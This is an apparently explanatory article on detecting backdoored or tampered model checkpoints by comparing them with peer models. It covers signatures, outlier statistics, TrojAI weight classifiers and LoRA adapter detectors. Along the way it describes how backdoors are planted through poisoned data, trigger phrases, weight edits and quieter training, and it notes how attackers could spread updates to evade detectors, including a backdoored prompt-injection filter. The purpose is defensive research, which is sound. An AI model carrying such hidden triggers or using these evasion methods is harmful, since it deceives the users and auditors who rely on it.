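# Detecting tampered or anomalous model checkpoints by comparison with peer models

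## What is compared, and what counts as an outlier

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. People download checkpoints from public model hubs, receive them from contractors, or collect them from rented computers after a training run, and must decide whether to trust them. Somebody may have altered the weights, or the training may have gone wrong, and in both cases the model can still answer ordinary questions as well as a sound one.

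An auditor can check a checkpoint for tampering by comparing it with peer models, which share its architecture and some or all of its training, and looking for differences that honest training would not produce. How well this works depends on which models serve as peers and how large a difference must be to count as an outlier.

### From recipe to checkpoint

Training starts from a set of weights and changes them step by step. At each step, the program measures the model's error on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The recipe is the data, code and settings used for a run, including the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the number of steps. The main random choices are the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. An auditor needs all of this to repeat a run. *PoTS* (2025), a proposal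 for checking a model by re-running its training steps, also includes the software and hardware configuration in the recipe. Even with the same configuration, the copies may differ slightly. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) lists noise in hardware and compilers among the causes of divergence between honest runs.

Many checkpoints in circulation are fine-tunes, which are base models trained further on a smaller set of examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's gives the weight difference, ΔW, which is the total change fine-tuning made to the weights. A variant that takes fewer resources freezes the base model and trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights. In LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix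 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The owner can distribute the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the base model.

### How a checkpoint becomes anomalous

The best-studied form of tampering is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A language model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In part of the training data, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the hidden behaviour appears, is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that the model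 answers correctly, unchanged, at about 0.88 for Khilar's models. Testing is unlikely to find the phrase by chance, because it is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads) and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. A trigger can also be a sentence structure, a biblical style, or a mention of future events, as in attacks listed by Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*.

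Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training set, which they can do even when the person running the training is honest. The threat is greater when the attacker runs the training. Jia and colleagues consider a client who pays a cloud provider to train a model and receives only the weights. A malicious provider can use as much poisoned data as it likes. It can also change the training itself, for instance by lowering the learning rate on the poisoned examples so that the backdoor leaves a fainter signal.

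An attacker who has the finished weights can edit them directly, without training. Liu and colleagues describe such an attack, which changes a small fraction of the weights, much as one would edit a model to correct a single fact. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) contrasts these edits with malicious adapters. An auditor can inspect or remove an adapter stored in its own file, but an edited base model may have no separate part to remove. With a trusted copy of the original, the auditor can still measure the edit directly, and the paper warns against assuming that small edits are undetectable.

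Some faults are accidental. *Lagged Coupling*, a 2026 study of how abilities develop during training, relied on public checkpoints of the language model Pythia-2.8B. An automatic check found that files the study was about to use contained identical weights under different checkpoint labels. The files had plausible sizes and loaded without error. Without the check, the study would have compared a model with itself and measured no change.

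### What hashes and signatures prove

A comparison of hashes caught the Pythia fault. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing even one bit of the file changes the number. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format that uses these hashes. The producer lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

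*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that a verified signature guarantees that nobody altered the files between the producer signing them and the recipient verifying them. Google (2023) points out that signing exposes attacks like PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited an open model to repeat a false claim and uploaded it under a look-alike name. Such a model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever signed it.

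A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. A producer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a backdoored model, and the signature will verify. An insider can also alter the weights between training and publication, so CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible and to add a second attestation when they publish. Producers can also sign claims about the data and process they used, but the recipient has to trust those claims. Hashes are of limited use for auditing a fine-tune because they show only whether two files are identical, not how much they differ, and every honest fine-tune differs from its base and from every other fine-tune.

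### Four kinds of peer

Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its base model is a poor way to detect tampering, because fine-tuning always moves the weights, as *SilentCall* (2026) notes in a study of backdoored software agents. A better test is whether the suspect's weights moved further than those of a clean model fine-tuned with the same recipe. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) shows how easily comparison with the base alone can mislead. For each backdoored model, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top of the vocabulary for several backdoored models, which looked like a detection, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the controls. The method was picking up words the model had learned to read, which the controls had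 also learned to read without learning the backdoor.

The closest peers are repeated runs from one starting point. Several parties train the same initial weights on the same data, with the same settings and for the same number of steps, so honest copies differ only because of randomness in training. Jia and colleagues keep these stretches of training short because the copies drift further apart with every step.

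Sibling fine-tunes share a base model and may differ in data or settings. Because they start from the same weights, the auditor can subtract the base from each and compare the differences weight by weight. But a sibling may be further from the base than its peers, and so look like an outlier, only because it was trained for longer or at a higher learning rate.

Models trained from different random starts are harder to compare. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the positions of the weights but not what the network computes. Two untampered models trained from different seeds can therefore look unrelated when the auditor subtracts one's weights from the other's. The auditor has to match up the units, use a summary that ignores their order, or use behavioural distance, which compares how the models respond to the same inputs.

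A labelled collection contains both clean models and deliberately tampered ones, each labelled as such. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, built such collections to test detectors. Unlike other kinds of peer, these collections include known tampered models, so the auditor can study what tampering looks like as well as what is normal.

There are four approaches to using these peers. The first trains a classifier on a labelled collection of them to recognize signs of tampering in the suspect model. The second uses only clean peers and treats a marked departure from them as suspicious. The third has several parties repeat the same stretch of training and compares the copies they return. In the fourth, an auditor re-runs recorded training steps and checks whether the resulting weights agree with those the trainer reported, without looking for outliers.

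### When a difference is large enough

*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) adopts the definition that an outlier is an observation that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data, whatever its cause. In the book's example, four of twenty measurements are wrong because somebody set the instrument incorrectly. Only one of the four stands out, at 17.64. The other three fall between 7.36 and 7.92, along with the correct measurements.

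To score a checkpoint, the auditor first reduces it to a number. For a fine-tune, a simple choice is the size of its update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Suppose that seven sibling fine-tunes have update sizes of 10.1, 9.8, 10.3, 10.0, 9.9, 10.2 and 13.0. The last looks like an outlier because the other six all lie between 9.8 and 10.3.

The z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

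z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here the mean is 10.47 and the standard deviation 1.13, so the last checkpoint scores (13.0 − 10.47) / 1.13, or about 2.2. A common rule flags scores above 3, but it does not flag this one because the odd value has pulled the mean towards itself and inflated the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give (n − 1)/√n as the largest possible z-score in a group of n values. For seven values that is 2.27, so the rule would not flag even an update size of a million.

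The median absolute deviation, or MAD, avoids this. The auditor takes the median of the values, works out how far each one lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The score, often called the anomaly index, is then

index = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the result on the scale of standard deviations when the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In the example, the median is 10.1 and the distances from it, in order, are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.9. The MAD is therefore 0.2, and the last checkpoint has an index of 2.9 / (1.4826 × 0.2), or about 9.8. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cutoff of 3.5.

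An auditor can adjust the z-score method to work for small groups. Grubbs' test, described in NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, keeps the same calculation but lowers the cutoff for small groups. Its formula gives a cutoff of about 2.0 for seven values at the 5% level, so the test flags the checkpoint at 13.0. But the test assumes a single outlier. If the checkpoint at 10.2 had also come in at 13.0, the two would have raised the mean and standard deviation enough that the test would flag neither. An auditor who already knows which siblings are clean can instead compute the mean and standard deviation from those alone, as Khilar does, which removes the ceiling on the z-score.

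| Score of a checkpoint at 13.0 | One of seven at 13.0 | Two of seven at 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| z-score, all seven included | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| MAD index, all seven included | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| z-score against the clean siblings only | 15.8 | 15.5 |

The MAD fails once about half the group is bad, and it can flag modest differences in a small, tight group. In a second example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, most of the ten values lie between 0.89 and 1.11, and a value of 0.76 scores 4.7. All of these scores depend on the assumption that an untampered suspect model is exchangeable with its peers, meaning it is equally likely to land at any rank among them.

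An auditor who has many numbers for each model can compare the full sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead of reducing each set to one number. The test statistic is the largest difference, across all values of x, between the shares of the two sets that lie at or below x. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for sets whose ranges do not overlap. *SilentCall* computes this statistic between the suspect and base models for each block of weights, takes the largest result, and compares it with the same figure for a clean fine-tune. The statistic ignores the position of the weights, so an edit that only shuffled the values within a block would leave that block's result at zero. Jia and colleagues apply the test to distances between models. They reject the hypothesis that a server is honest when a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

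Any cutoff produces some false alarms, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags. Khilar's method flagged two of six clean models when their recipe differed from that of the reference models, and none after a correction for the overall size of the update. Six models are too few to estimate the rate precisely, because a detector with a true rate of 20% would still flag none of them about a quarter of the time. The rate also rises with the number of comparisons. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that one draw from a standard normal distribution has a 0.00135 probability of reaching 3, while the largest of 100 draws has a 0.126 probability. *UMD* (2023), a method for finding backdoored classifiers, therefore adjusts its cutoff to the number of comparisons.

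Researchers often avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random tampered model above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If three clean models score 1, 2 and 4 and two tampered ones score 3 and 5, the tampered model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. One method in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reached 0.76 on a set of object-detection models, which means it ranked about three in four pairs correctly. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) turned to the AUC after finding that a popular cutoff, a MAD index of 2, sometimes gave very high false positive rates. The AUC makes detectors easier to compare, but someone deciding whether to accept a single checkpoint still needs a cutoff, and the chance that a checkpoint flagged at that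 cutoff was tampered with depends on how rare tampering is.

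## First view: learn the signs of tampering from labelled models

An auditor who has many models, each labelled clean or tampered, can treat detection as an ordinary classification problem. The auditor trains a classifier to learn which patterns in the models' weights go with tampering, then uses it to score a suspect model from its weights. This doesn't require running the suspect model, finding test inputs for it or guessing the trigger.

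The case for learning the signs, instead of working them out in advance, is that intuition about them can be wrong. For example, one might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights than a clean one, because it must react strongly to a small trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a set of image classifiers and found that the average size of the weights separated clean from poisoned models no better than guessing. The sizes were informative when taken layer by layer. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), given the size of each layer's weights separately, labelled 64% of held-out models correctly.

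### The TrojAI collections

Much of the evidence for this approach comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The programme assumed that a buyer has outsourced the training and must check the finished model without seeing the training data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, describes 19,264 models, about half of which contain a trojan, the programme's word for a backdoor. The models range from networks of a few layers to language models with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

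The programme ran in rounds, each on one kind of task. It started with image classification and added text analysis, object detection, malware detection, agents trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and finally large language models. For each round, the organisers published a set of labelled training models and kept further sets hidden. Competing teams built detectors from the training models and sent them to a server at NIST, which ran them offline on the hidden test models. A team could submit about every twelve hours, so it could gradually tune its detector to the test scores. The organisers used another hidden set, the holdout models, to measure the extent of this tuning.

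In the early image rounds, the models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon. To make the polygon work on only one class of sign, the organisers often also put it on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so the model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. In some models the polygon worked only in one part of the picture, or only in one colour.

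A trigger that works on every class can leave a more obvious sign. Such a trigger has to work alongside the features of any input, and a team at the University of California, San Diego found that the target class's row in the last layer's weight matrix tends to have an unusually large sum. The normal range of these sums differs between architectures and datasets, so even this simple test works better when labelled models are used to set its threshold.

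False positives were a problem throughout the programme. A model that keeps misclassifying one kind of sign may have a trojan, or it may just be badly trained. The organisers tried to separate these cases by requiring high accuracy and by training the models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake in a model without a backdoor. They set aside more than 28,000 further models that missed the accuracy requirement or were surplus. An auditor checking downloads from a public hub has no such filter, and a classifier built from the TrojAI models has been trained on few clean models that perform poorly.

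Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, but that it "degrades significantly" on large, complex architectures. As the models grew, trigger inversion became arguably the most successful approach. It runs the suspect model many times, adjusting the input until one acts like a trigger. This takes far more computation than weight analysis, but it gives the auditor a candidate trigger to test, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability.

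### From millions of weights to one score

Huster and colleagues asked whether a weighted sum of a model's weights is enough to tell clean models from poisoned ones. Their method compares weights position by position, so they train a separate classifier for each architecture.

To make the models comparable, the researchers first normalize their weights. In most of the rounds they used, the models were fine-tuned from a common base, so they subtract the weights of that base, the reference model, from each one. They also divide the values in each tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by their standard deviation. Subtracting first means that the division acts on the update, ΔW, removing its overall size and leaving its pattern. Without the scaling, subtraction would not affect whether a weighted sum can separate the models, because it shifts them all by the same amount. When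 the researchers left out the reference model, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in an object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

The researchers next choose which tensors to use. A normalisation layer may have 64 weights, while the table that represents a language model's vocabulary may have 20 million. Even if the small layer were more informative, the large table could outweigh it because of its size. The researchers therefore train a small classifier on each tensor alone, test it on held-out training models, and keep the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC.

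Within those tensors, they score each weight by how well it separates the two groups on its own:

score = |AUC − 0.5|

Suppose one weight is higher in the poisoned model in 80% of clean-poisoned pairs, and another is lower in 80% of them. Their AUCs are 0.8 and 0.2, so both score 0.3 and are equally useful. The researchers keep the 1,000 weights with the highest scores.

With so many weights to choose from, some will separate the clean training models from the poisoned ones by luck. Suppose there are 50 clean models, 50 poisoned ones, and 10 million independent weights unrelated to the poisoning. The AUC of each weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups would all have an AUC above about 0.73 or below about 0.27. A detector's performance on the models used to build it is therefore a poor guide to its performance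 on new ones, which is why the hidden test models matter so much.

Finally, logistic regression turns the 1,000 selected values, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀, into a probability that the model is poisoned:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

Training picks the coefficients w and the constant b that bring p close to 1 for poisoned models and close to 0 for clean ones. The researchers tune only one setting, which limits the size of the coefficients. They try values between 0.0001 and 10,000, testing each 30 times on a random tenth of the training models.

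### Why the order of hidden units matters

Comparing weights position by position usually works for fine-tunes of one base, but not for models trained from different random starts, whose hidden units can be in different orders. A small network with one input and two hidden units shows the problem:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

The incoming weights are (2, −1) and the outgoing weights are (3, 5). For x = 1 the output is 6, and for x = −1 it is 5. Swapping the two units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weight, gives

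f(x) = 5 × max(0, −x) + 3 × max(0, 2x)

This is the same sum in a different order, so the output is the same for every x. But the incoming weights are now (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights are (5, 3). Subtracting the second network's weights from the first's gives (3, −3) and (−2, 2), although the networks do the same thing. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and random training is equally likely to arrive at any of them.

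Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both networks then have the same incoming weights (−1, 2) and outgoing weights (3, 5). After sorting, each position in the list refers to a rank, such as the hundredth-smallest weight in the tensor, rather than a particular connection, so it means the same thing in every model.

Sorting also discards information. A network with incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weights (5, 3) gives 10 for x = 1 and 3 for x = −1, so it computes a different function from the other two, but all three look identical after sorting. The researchers tried other methods, including matching up the units of different models before comparing them, but none reliably did better than sorting.

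They tested the effect on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which were all trained from random weights, and on fine-tuned models from TrojAI's round 11. ResNets, MobileNets and vision transformers are families of image networks.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, 10 kinds of object | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
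| ResNet, 100 kinds of object | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | Common base | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | Common base | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | Common base | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting turned some useless detectors into good ones for the models with random starts, but for the fine-tunes it discarded positions that already matched across models. The harm from this is less clear than it appears in the table, because a sorted version of the method matched the unsorted version's 0.99 on the full set of round 11 test models. In the question-answering round, however, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the models share a starting point before choosing a method.

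Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can also reorder the units deliberately without harming the model or the backdoor. If the model is a fine-tune, subtracting the base weights would then compare mismatched units. The auditor would probably notice, because ΔW would be far larger than any honest fine-tuning produces, but the position-by-position classifier would be useless until someone restored the order.

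### Results on the hidden test models

The table compares the unsorted linear classifier with two alternatives. The first is a pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), described in the TrojAI final report. It computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and matrix norms, and gives them to a classifier. The second is the best competing entry on the public leaderboard when Huster and colleagues wrote their paper. All figures except the numbers of models are AUCs.

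| Round and task | Labelled training models | Linear classifier | Layer statistics (ICSI) | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 288 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
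| 16, reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Five of the six results for the linear classifier are good, and they are more impressive because the researchers used the same procedure throughout, while rival teams generally adapted theirs to each round. In the two reinforcement-learning rounds, the classifier did well without sorting even though the models started from random weights. Misaligned units are evidently a much more serious problem for some kinds of model than for others.

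The exception is Round 13, where the linear classifier did hardly better than guessing. That round's test models differed from its training models in both their general make-up and their triggers. The classifier was also confident in its mistakes. TrojAI measured this with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. The classifier scored 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50%" for every model. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used trigger inversion.

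A high AUC does not guarantee usable probabilities, even when the test models resemble the training models. In round 16, the linear classifier ranked 89% of pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering "50%" every time. Many TrojAI detectors had this problem, which was one reason the organisers changed their main measure from cross-entropy to the AUC.

An unfamiliar trigger alone does not necessarily defeat the classifier. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks from random starts to recognise items of clothing. Some were clean, and the others had either a checkerboard pattern or a faint watermark as the trigger. They built a detector from clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, but fell to between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. The two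 triggers evidently left similar traces when the task, the architecture and the rest of the training stayed the same. In round 13, more than the trigger had changed, which is closer to what an auditor faces with a suspect model from an unknown source.

The method also needs many labelled models. About 50 for each architecture were generally enough, although sorting cut this to 20 for the clothing classifiers. Round 9 had 210 training models, but these were split across nine combinations of language task and architecture, leaving about 23 to train each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. They did better when the researchers added models from the test set, which the organisers had since released. Every classifier then scored at least 0.6 on the holdout models, and the average was 0.77, though some combinations remained hard.

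### Five numbers for each attention matrix

Adapters suit this approach well. They are small, people share them in large numbers, and all adapters for a base model attach to the same frozen weights, so the hidden units are already in the same order. An auditor can also train hundreds of them with modest compute, which makes it much easier to build a labelled collection.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. The numbers come from one attention layer, the part of a language model that lets it use other words in the text while it processes the current one. The layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which words to use, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix passes the result to the rest of the model. The adapter adds an update ΔW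 to each of the four.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Reordering the rows or columns of the matrix leaves these values unchanged. The researchers use adapters of rank 16, so each update has at most 16 singular values above zero, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₁₆. For each update they compute five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, the technical name for the size of the update
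- the concentration, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₆)
- the entropy, H = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, where πᵢ is the share of σᵢ in the sum of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

Concentration and entropy measure how much one pattern dominates the update. With four singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4, the concentration is 0.25 and the entropy 1.39. With values of 13, 1, 1 and 1, which have the same sum, the concentration is 0.81 and the entropy 0.69. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to resemble the second case, because a rule such as "when this phrase appears, give that answer" is simple enough for one strong pattern to encode.

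The researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The clean adapters came from eight public datasets covering instructions, reasoning, questions, code and classification. Half of the poisoned adapters used the rare token "cf" as their trigger and half used the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to four-fifths of the calibration adapters and used the rest to set the cutoff. On 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, the detector made no mistakes for any of the three base models. With only 50 clean adapters tested, though, the false positive rate could still be several per cent.

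The most useful statistic differed by base model. Averaged over the four matrices, it was concentration for Qwen (AUC 0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm were the weakest for all three, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. Separability also varied by layer, with layer 21 scoring 0.79 and layer 9 scoring 0.07 on a combined measure from 0 to 1. An auditor checking adapters for another base model would therefore have to build a new labelled collection and refit the detector.

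The test was also easier than the perfect score suggests. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the calibration adapters, so the detector only had to recognise new copies of known attacks. The clean adapters did not include controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, who trained models on the trigger with normal answers. Without such controls, it is hard to tell whether the detector responds to the backdoor or to any training that repeats a short phrase many times.

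PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, is an earlier detector for adapters. According to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, it trains a classifier directly on the adapter's parameters rather than on a few statistics for each matrix. Khilar lists it among the detectors that reach an AUC of 1.00 from the weights alone.

### A different signal in a different collection

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, but with nearly the opposite kind of statistic. The adapters turned the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. The trigger, a reference to an internet standard, made the filter label an attack as harmless. Lelle measured the size of the adapter's update to each of the 196 matrices it changes, adjusted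 for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of these sizes. All 30 poisoned adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

In this collection, the statistics based on size did best, while most measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle therefore rejects the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant pattern. The two studies may disagree because their collections were built differently. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, so a slightly larger update could stand out. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues learned eight different tasks, and the differences between tasks could easily hide such an increase. Their poisoned adapters also had to learn a new fixed response, a variant of the word "HACK", whereas Lelle's only had to give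 one of their two usual answers in the wrong place. A classifier trained on either collection could miss the signs that matter in the other.

Lelle's separation is also narrower than an AUC of 1.00 suggests. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean adapters lie between 1.024 and 1.052 and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The gap between the groups is about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters, so a fifth clean adapter could well have fallen in the gap.

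The statistic may not measure the backdoor itself, either. Lelle also trained adapters with only 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples. The trigger worked on at most 1.7% of attacks, the same as for a clean adapter, yet the statistic was already higher than for any clean adapter. It was even higher with 5 or 10 poisoned examples than with 15 or 20, when the trigger had begun to work. Perhaps the statistic rises when an adapter has to fit examples whose labels contradict the rest of the data. It would still help an auditor who wants to know whether somebody has interfered with the training set, but honest labelling errors might raise it too.

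Changes in the recipe or the base model also disrupt the measurements. A cutoff set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The auditor can easily correct this by reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and setting a separate cutoff for each rank. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the AUC of the best statistic from the Qwen experiments dropped to 0.56, while other measures of size separated the six adapters perfectly.

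### Why larger models are harder

Khilar argues that weight-based detection weakens with scale, citing a fall in AUC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The figures come from Lelle, who repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model. The best caught nine of the poisoned adapters at a cutoff that flagged no clean ones.

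Lelle attributes the fall to the seed, which set the adapter's starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of examples to poison. On the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ on average, about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the larger model, the average increase was only 0.53 × 10⁻⁶, about a quarter of the standard deviation. The seed predicted an adapter's value better than whether it had been poisoned. Adapters trained with seed 1 had values between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ however many poisoned examples they had, and those trained with seed 42 had values between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵.

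The results for the two sizes are not fully comparable. In five of the 19 poisoned adapters for the larger model, the trigger worked on 15% of attacks or fewer, so there was little backdoor to detect. The 30 for the smaller model all had at least 15 poisoned examples, and even with 15 the trigger worked on 31% of attacks on average. But weak backdoors cannot explain the whole fall, because the larger model's adapters with 15 poisoned examples had values in the same range as the clean ones even though the trigger worked on 96% of attacks. With only four clean adapters, the exact figure of 0.65 is uncertain, but the values clearly no longer separate all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones.

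Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. Reese and colleagues reason that adding a backdoor to a network that uses all its weights for its main task changes some of them noticeably, while in an oversized network the change can be spread thinly over many weights that matter little. In one of their experiments, with the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed, detection grew less accurate as the models grew larger. Similarly, Huster and colleagues' detector did better in round 9 on the simpler question-answering models than on RoBERTa, the most complex of the three. Both results could have another cause, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge for their own. A larger model has more weights to choose from, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid picking ones that separate the groups by chance.

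TrojAI's organisers reduced the training sets over the years to encourage more general detectors, from 1,000 or more models in each of the first four image rounds to 12 and 11 in the two detection rounds for large language models. The linear classifier needs about 50, so the programme's conclusion about large models reflects a shortage of labelled examples as well as the size of the models. Lelle's result also does not show what a bigger collection could achieve, because it concerns single statistics and not a classifier trained on hundreds of adapters.

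Those examples are hard to collect for full models because the files are so large. The 24 models in one of the language-model rounds take up about 305 gigabytes, or nearly 13 gigabytes each, while 2,664 text classifiers from an early round take up only 35 gigabytes in total. Adapters need much less storage, which is one reason the best recent results for language models come from them.

Running the model may be better when the weights give no clear answer. Lelle also built a detector that puts each possible trigger phrase in front of known attacks and checks whether the filter then labels unusually many of them as harmless. With its cutoff set on the smaller model, the detector flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the larger model and passed the only clean adapter. But it depends on guessing something close to the trigger. The test phrases included other references to internet standards,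 and when Lelle removed all of these in the experiments on the smaller model, the detector missed some of the weaker backdoors.

A labelled collection can contain only the attacks that its builders thought of. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about their detector, and they warn that an attacker who does could train the adapter to spread the malicious update over more matrices or more singular values. The auditor could add such adapters to the collection and retrain the classifier, but only after learning of the attack. The main attraction of detectors that need no tampered examples is that they do not have to be shown an attack first.

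## Second view: clean peers alone define what is normal

An auditor can collect only clean models, measure how much they vary, and flag a suspect model that falls outside that range. This makes no assumption about the attack. Clean models are also easy to get, because anyone with the training recipe and enough computing time can train more.

The drawback is that clean models alone do not show which departures from normal indicate tampering. A classifier trained on both clean and tampered models can learn to ignore unrelated differences, such as those caused by slightly longer training. A detector trained only on clean models will flag a model that was trained longer, unless training length also varied among the clean models.

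### Testing the idea against labelled models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches directly in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. Their detector judges a model by its outputs, not its weights. It feeds the model ten inputs, joins the outputs into one list, and passes the list to a small neural network that gives a score. Training adjusts both the network and the ten inputs to make the outputs as informative as possible. They trained one version on 2,048 clean models and 2,048 models with randomly chosen backdoors, and another on clean models alone. They tested both versions on classifiers whose backdoor trigger was a small patch, a short stretch of signal or a phrase.

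| Task | AUC, clean models only | AUC, clean and tampered models |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 10 kinds of object | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Spoken commands | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

Xu and colleagues do not explain why the clean-only version gave uneven results. Part of the reason may be that the peer models were inaccurate. They assumed that the auditor has only 2% of the training data, while the attacker has 50%. On the object task, the auditor's clean models were right 39% of the time and the clean suspects 61%, so even a clean suspect differed from the models meant to define normal.

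The experiment also weakens the argument against labelled collections. The researchers tried an attack that neither version had been trained on, in which the attacker generates a trigger from the finished model and retrains the model without the original data. The version trained on random backdoors had an AUC of at least 0.98 on both image tasks, while the clean-only version did no better than guessing. Training on a varied enough collection can evidently help a detector recognize some attacks that the collection doesn't include.

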